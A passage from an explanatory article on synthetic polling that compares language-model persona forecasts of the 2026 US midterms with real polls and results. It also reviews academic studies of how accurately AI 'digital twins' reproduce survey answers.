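The real polls did better on every measure, and the lean accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in squared error. But with only 14 races, a single one in which the synthetic forecast missed by 20 points and the polls missed by 3 could produce the whole difference, and one extra correctly called winner means almost nothing. The races also took place on one day under one president, so they amount to a single observation of the lean. Verasight used preliminary returns from 5 November, two days after the vote. Later counts could change all the errors, though a general shift toward either party would move both leans equally.

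The polling average also had an advantage because it combined many pollsters, whose separate mistakes partly cancel, while the synthetic forecasts came from a single setup. Individual pollsters varied widely in accuracy. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races, though some had polled only four or five of the races. Their mean errors on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Those surveys were taken closer to election day than Verasight's forecasts, so the figures don't show where the synthetic poll would have ranked. However, they suggest that a campaign relying on one real pollster might have done much better or worse than the average.

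Polls also did poorly that year. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss in either direction of 2.8 points since 1998. They did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. The lean in Verasight's comparison was less unusual, because opinion still has time to move that far from an election. In *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, published in October, Morris (2026) put the typical miss at 3.7 points with 18 days to go.

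Morris mostly blames pollsters' models of who would vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the actual result for the House. He concludes that pollsters interviewed the right people but misjudged which of them would vote, particularly when they relied heavily on whether someone had voted before. This conclusion is also convenient for Verasight, which supplied the interviews. He concedes that his check would miss the bias that would arise if Trump voters who switched to the Democrats were less willing to take surveys.

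Turnout may also explain part of the synthetic lean. Trump won by 1.5 points in 2024, but people who voted in 2026 had favoured Harris by about 5, according to the Voter Poll survey. A synthetic population that matches the 2024 result will therefore be too Republican unless the pollster adjusts for who stays home. If turnout contributed to the lean, the test measured Verasight's turnout assumptions as well as the language model's ability to imitate voters.

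Verasight found the largest subgroup errors among young people, independents who leaned to neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. The 2024 nonvoters backed Democrats by 71 to 25 percent in the Voter Poll, so personas closer to an even split would have pushed the forecasts toward Republicans. The synthetic respondents got the direction of most group differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size.

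Verasight advertises itself as a main supplier of data to the Voter Poll, so the subgroup comparison isn't independent of the company, though the election returns are. The result also fits the marketing in a separate post, where Verasight promotes national polls that used its data as having come within about 2 points of the House vote, when the averages were off by more than 4.

### A forecast for the House

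Researchers at the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford made their own synthetic forecast of House races in the same midterms. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), published through the journal PS: Political Science & Politics, describes their attempt to imitate how a person arrives at a survey answer. They gave each persona a biography and memories of important events, and gave some personas news as well. The model then generated several stages of reasoning before answering whether the persona would vote and for whom. The researchers turned one week's answers into national and district estimates using multilevel regression and post-stratification, which draws on data from similar groups to estimate each one.

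The synthetic poll had Democrats winning the national House vote by 18.7 points, when the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. Democrats won by about 14 points, 56 percent to 42 (Montanaro and Conley, 2026, *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*). Provisional figures in King (2026), *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*, put the margin at 13.7 points. By that count, the synthetic poll and the polling average were each off by 5 points, with the synthetic poll overstating the Democratic margin and the average understating it.

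This result is better for synthetic polling than the Senate test, but one national figure is weak evidence. Jonaitis and colleagues warn of a persistent leftward bias and say their comparisons don't establish predictive accuracy. Their richer personas produced a more Democratic estimate than personas with only demographic traits.

The two synthetic forecasts leaned in opposite directions in the same election. Some disagreement is natural because they covered different races and used different methods, but a buyer could not have corrected for the lean by assuming that language models always favour one party. Buyers of real polls faced a similar difficulty, since 2026 was the first year since 2012 in which polls underestimated Democrats overall.

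Election results can test predictions of votes, but pollsters mostly measure opinions. Verasight also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results were still unpublished when the Senate report appeared. Once the results are published, anyone can compare the synthetic answers with real people's answers to questions whose results the model could not have seen.

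## What other researchers found, and the uses of AI that remain

Academics, most of whom don't sell surveys, were testing synthetic respondents more than two years before Morris published his first report. Their early results were encouraging.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, personas based on real people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and compared the model's vote choices with those people's own. They concluded that a model given thousands of real backgrounds can reflect how ideas, attitudes and social circumstances are related, a property they called algorithmic fidelity. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, cite this work among the evidence that models can reproduce the overall answers to some questions and familiar links between people's traits and attitudes.

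Vote choice is an easy test, though, because a persona that includes someone's party gives most of the answer away.

### Averages, relationships and repeatability

In 2023 political scientists ran a harder test, using data from 7,530 people in the 2016 and 2020 rounds of the same survey. They had ChatGPT 3.5 predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how warmly each person would feel toward groups such as Muslims, immigrants and the two parties. The average ratings put the groups in roughly the right order, and each fell within one standard deviation of the real average, a loose standard. But the synthetic ratings varied much less than the real ones.

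The researchers then ran regressions to estimate how each trait relates to these feelings, holding the other traits constant. In the synthetic data, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those, or roughly 15 percent of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign. A political scientist relying on ChatGPT could have got the averages about right but drawn the wrong conclusions about which people hold these feelings and why.

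Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, studied how attitudes relate to one another. Someone's view on gun control, for example, is an imperfect clue to their view on abortion. The researchers compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions, measuring among other things how much of the variation in answers a single underlying dimension could explain. As the title indicates, the personas did not reproduce the structure of real people's beliefs.

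In the 2023 test, the same prompt also gave different results in April and July, because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Even changing the order in which a prompt lists a person's traits can move a topline by ten points or more.

Newer AI systems can give steadier results from week to week. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research network's blog, describes how Steffen Jahn and three colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat substitutes in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of people and generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could reproduce their own earlier results surprisingly well, but they were not as good at reproducing the human results. So a company that runs a simulation twice and gets the same figure has learned very little about whether the figure is right.

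### Digital twins of real people

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave the model far more information. They interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built a digital twin from each transcript, much as Gallup is now doing with Simile. Their main result was a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, according to *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025).

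Relative accuracy allows for people's own inconsistency by dividing the twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when asked again. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, a twin with a relative accuracy of 85 percent would match 68 percent of their answers. The adjustment is reasonable, since nobody should expect a twin to be more consistent than the person it imitates, but it raises every score, including the score for guessing.

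Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia Business School, ran 19 studies on people and their digital twins, which were GPT-4.1 personas. Each persona contained one person's answers to 500 earlier questions, which had taken nearly two and a half hours to complete. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from willingness to share an article to the likelihood of applying for a job. Many of the studies were new, so their results could not have been in GPT-4.1's training data.

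The researchers scored each outcome by dividing the average gap between twin and person by the length of the answer scale and subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answers 4 on a five-point scale when the person answered 3 scores 75 percent. The twins averaged 74.8 percent. In an earlier study, the same pool of people scored 81.7 percent against their own previous answers, which would put the twins' relative accuracy at about 92 percent. That is less impressive than it looks, because random answers scored 62.9 percent, or 77 percent in relative terms. Personas with only 14 demographic and political facts did about as well as the full twins.

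Park and colleagues used different questions, so this baseline doesn't apply to their 85 percent figure. But it shows why such a figure means little without a baseline.

The extra information did help the model tell people apart. In one of the 19 studies, the correlation between synthetic and human answers rose from 0.11 with the basic facts to 0.56 with the full persona, while accuracy barely changed. A model can put people in roughly the right order and still miss their actual answers. Across all the outcomes, the average correlation was only about 0.2, but an ordinary machine-learning model would have needed about 180 people's answers to the new question to do as well. That comparison favours the language model, and Morris's first four reports lack one like it.

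A pollster needs the average, however, and the full twins estimated it no better than the basic personas did. Their estimates were off by 0.352 standard deviations on average, about as much as a random sample of eight people would be (1/0.352² ≈ 8). Peng and colleagues round the sample size to ten.

The twins did worse on politics than on social behaviour and personality, whereas Morris and Leff found that synthetic samples did best on politics. The results probably differ because Morris and Leff compared percentages for whole samples, often on questions where party decides the answer, while Peng and colleagues matched twins to individuals on outcomes from experiments.

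### A favourable result from Chile

González-Bustamante and colleagues used a particularly good benchmark, a survey for which the Centro de Estudios Públicos interviewed 1,482 Chileans face to face in August and September 2024, with a response rate of 61 percent. The researchers built a persona for each respondent and put 16 of the survey's questions to four models, once with demographic facts alone and once with political interest and ideology added.

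They report accuracy above 0.90 on questions about trust in institutions such as the police, the Catholic Church and political parties. Results varied considerably by question, and the models did less well on the state of the economy. The closest matches were for people aged 45 to 59.

An accuracy of 0.90 also needs to be compared with a baseline. If 90 percent of people distrust political parties, a model that makes every persona distrust them would score 0.90 without using any information about individuals. The researchers also report the F1-score, which combines precision (how many of the model's "distrust" answers are correct) with recall (how many of the real distrusters it finds). But for the common answer, the same model would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1-score of 0.95. Only an F1-score that gives the rare answers equal weight would show that the model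 doesn't distinguish between individuals.

The study, which Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting paid for, is therefore good evidence that models can match many Chileans' answers on some subjects, but weaker evidence that the models can identify which Chileans hold the minority view.

### Pew's test

Pew published the main recent American test by an organisation independent of Verasight. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues (2026) examined whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins performed poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

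Pew also surveys people, so it has some stake in the question. But it publishes its findings for free, and a cheap substitute that worked would save it a lot of money.

Smith reports that, besides exaggerating differences between groups, the synthetic samples made some answers look nearly universal. The two errors can easily occur together. If a model gives almost every Republican the typical Republican answer and almost every Democrat the typical Democratic one, the sample will show too little disagreement within each party and too large a gap between them. Kennedy had already warned in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, published in May, that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

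Models do even worse on less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This weakens the case for using them to represent groups that pollsters find hard to reach.

### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Morris's latest tests seem to contradict Pew's. The personas that Morris and colleagues built from census data made Democrats and Republicans look too similar, and Verasight's Senate forecasts understated most differences between groups.

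One possible reason is how researchers ask the model for answers. If 100 personas share a description, and the real people who fit it would split 60 to 40 on a question, asking for each persona's most likely answer gives 100 to 0. Asking for probabilities can give 60 to 40, or a split closer to 50 to 50 if the model's probabilities understate the majority.

The table extends this example to two groups. In the last column, the model's probabilities are all half as far from 50 percent as they should be.

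| Percentage saying yes in each group | Real people | Likeliest answer only | Hedged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups have opposite majorities | 60 and 40 (gap of 20) | 100 and 0 (gap of 100) | 55 and 45 (gap of 10) |
| Both groups have a majority for yes | 80 and 60 (gap of 20) | 100 and 100 (no gap) | 65 and 55 (gap of 10) |

Asking a model only for the most likely answer can make a modest difference between groups look total, or erase it. If the model instead gives hedged probabilities, the difference shrinks in both cases.

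Morris's own results fit this fairly well. When he asked for single answers about health care, the model greatly exaggerated the gap between rich and poor. When he switched to probabilities, the gap between the parties was too small, though the way he assigned political traits to the personas may have contributed. The nearly universal answers in Pew's samples would also fit a model that keeps choosing the most likely option.

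But the answer format can't fully explain why synthetic partisans come out too extreme. The 2023 test of ChatGPT asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and averaged 30 of them for each person, which left plenty of room for moderate views. The synthetic Democrats and Republicans were still too extreme, often by 10 to 20 points.

The errors also depend on the topic and the model. Ratto (2026, *When LLMs Speak for Groups*) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. For example, they erased real differences in access to services but exaggerated others by education, sex and race. Sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A buyer therefore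 can't correct a synthetic crosstab by widening or narrowing all the gaps between groups.

Ratto also found that the models' estimates for groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. This can happen even when a model gets the direction of a difference right. Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 50 percent of an equal number of non-graduates agree with something. Using the average of 55 percent for both groups is off by 5 points each time. A model that estimates 75 and 50 percent correctly shows that graduates agree more, but its average error is 7.5 points.

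A buyer with only synthetic data wouldn't know the true average, but even a small poll of real people would give a rough estimate of it. The result is damaging for a product that promises to answer for any group. The errors were larger for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job. Peng and colleagues likewise found that their twins were more accurate for better-educated and richer people.

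### Where synthetic answers can still be useful

Morris accepts several uses for synthetic answers, including testing software. A pollster checking that a questionnaire skips the right questions, or that a program produces its tables correctly, needs plausible answers, but they don't have to be true.

He also accepts them as a rough baseline for spotting odd results. If a new survey put Trump's approval at 70 percent and a simulation put it at 40, the pollster should check for a coding mistake. On a less familiar subject, though, the simulation may be wrong. GPT-4o mini's zoning figures, for example, would have made a sound poll look suspect.

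Morris would allow synthetic respondents in pilot tests too, before a researcher pays for interviews. They might reveal a missing answer option or a confusing instruction, but they are a poor guide to how many people to interview. The researchers behind the 2023 ChatGPT test illustrate this with a study of whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. For a 99 percent chance of detecting a change, the number of people needed is roughly

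n = (1.96 + 2.33)² × (s / d)²

where d is the size of the change and s is the standard deviation. With the real survey's values, 7.8 and 31.4, the answer is about 300 people. ChatGPT overstated the change and understated the variation, giving 12.5 and 16.1, which imply only 33 people after a small-sample correction. A researcher who trusted that figure would probably have run a study far too small to find the effect.

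Morris grants that synthetic toplines can be close on partisan questions that are polled often. Verasight makes the same concession in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* for "frequently asked and highly polarized" questions such as Trump's approval rating. But Morris doubts that synthetic toplines add anything new, and plenty of polls already cover these questions. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion, though it is exploring other uses.

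The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, commissioned a task force on AI that reached a position much like Morris's. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) see a role for synthetic answers in "clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work, or exploratory diagnostics" but particularly serious risks in other uses. The group was not hostile to the technology. Its co-chairs work at Microsoft Research and Gallup, and one of them, Jenny Marlar, co-wrote Gallup's announcement of its own digital-twin research.

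Rothschild and colleagues see less risk in using AI to draft, edit and translate questionnaires, because an expert normally reviews the wording before respondents see it. They also warn against assuming that a model good at one task will be good at another.

Statisticians have long used synthetic data to fill in missing answers. In multiple imputation, they replace each missing answer with several plausible values, and the differences among those values reflect the uncertainty. A language model could generate these values from a respondent's other answers. The Columbia results suggest that such answers would contain some real information. But the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so an analyst who filled many gaps this way could get a sample that is too uniform and a margin of error that is too small. Rothschild and colleagues call for documentation, human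 validation, and checks on how much the results depend on the setup for any AI modelling done after data collection.

Other researchers have studied whether AI can sort open-ended answers into categories, with mixed results. Rothschild and colleagues conclude that models can match human coders on some tasks at much lower cost, but that the results can change with the prompt or model version.

The task force wants researchers who use AI in a survey to disclose which tasks the AI performed, how they validated and supervised its work, and how many human respondents took part. By that standard, Heartland Forward would have disclosed that its maternal health "poll" had no human respondents.
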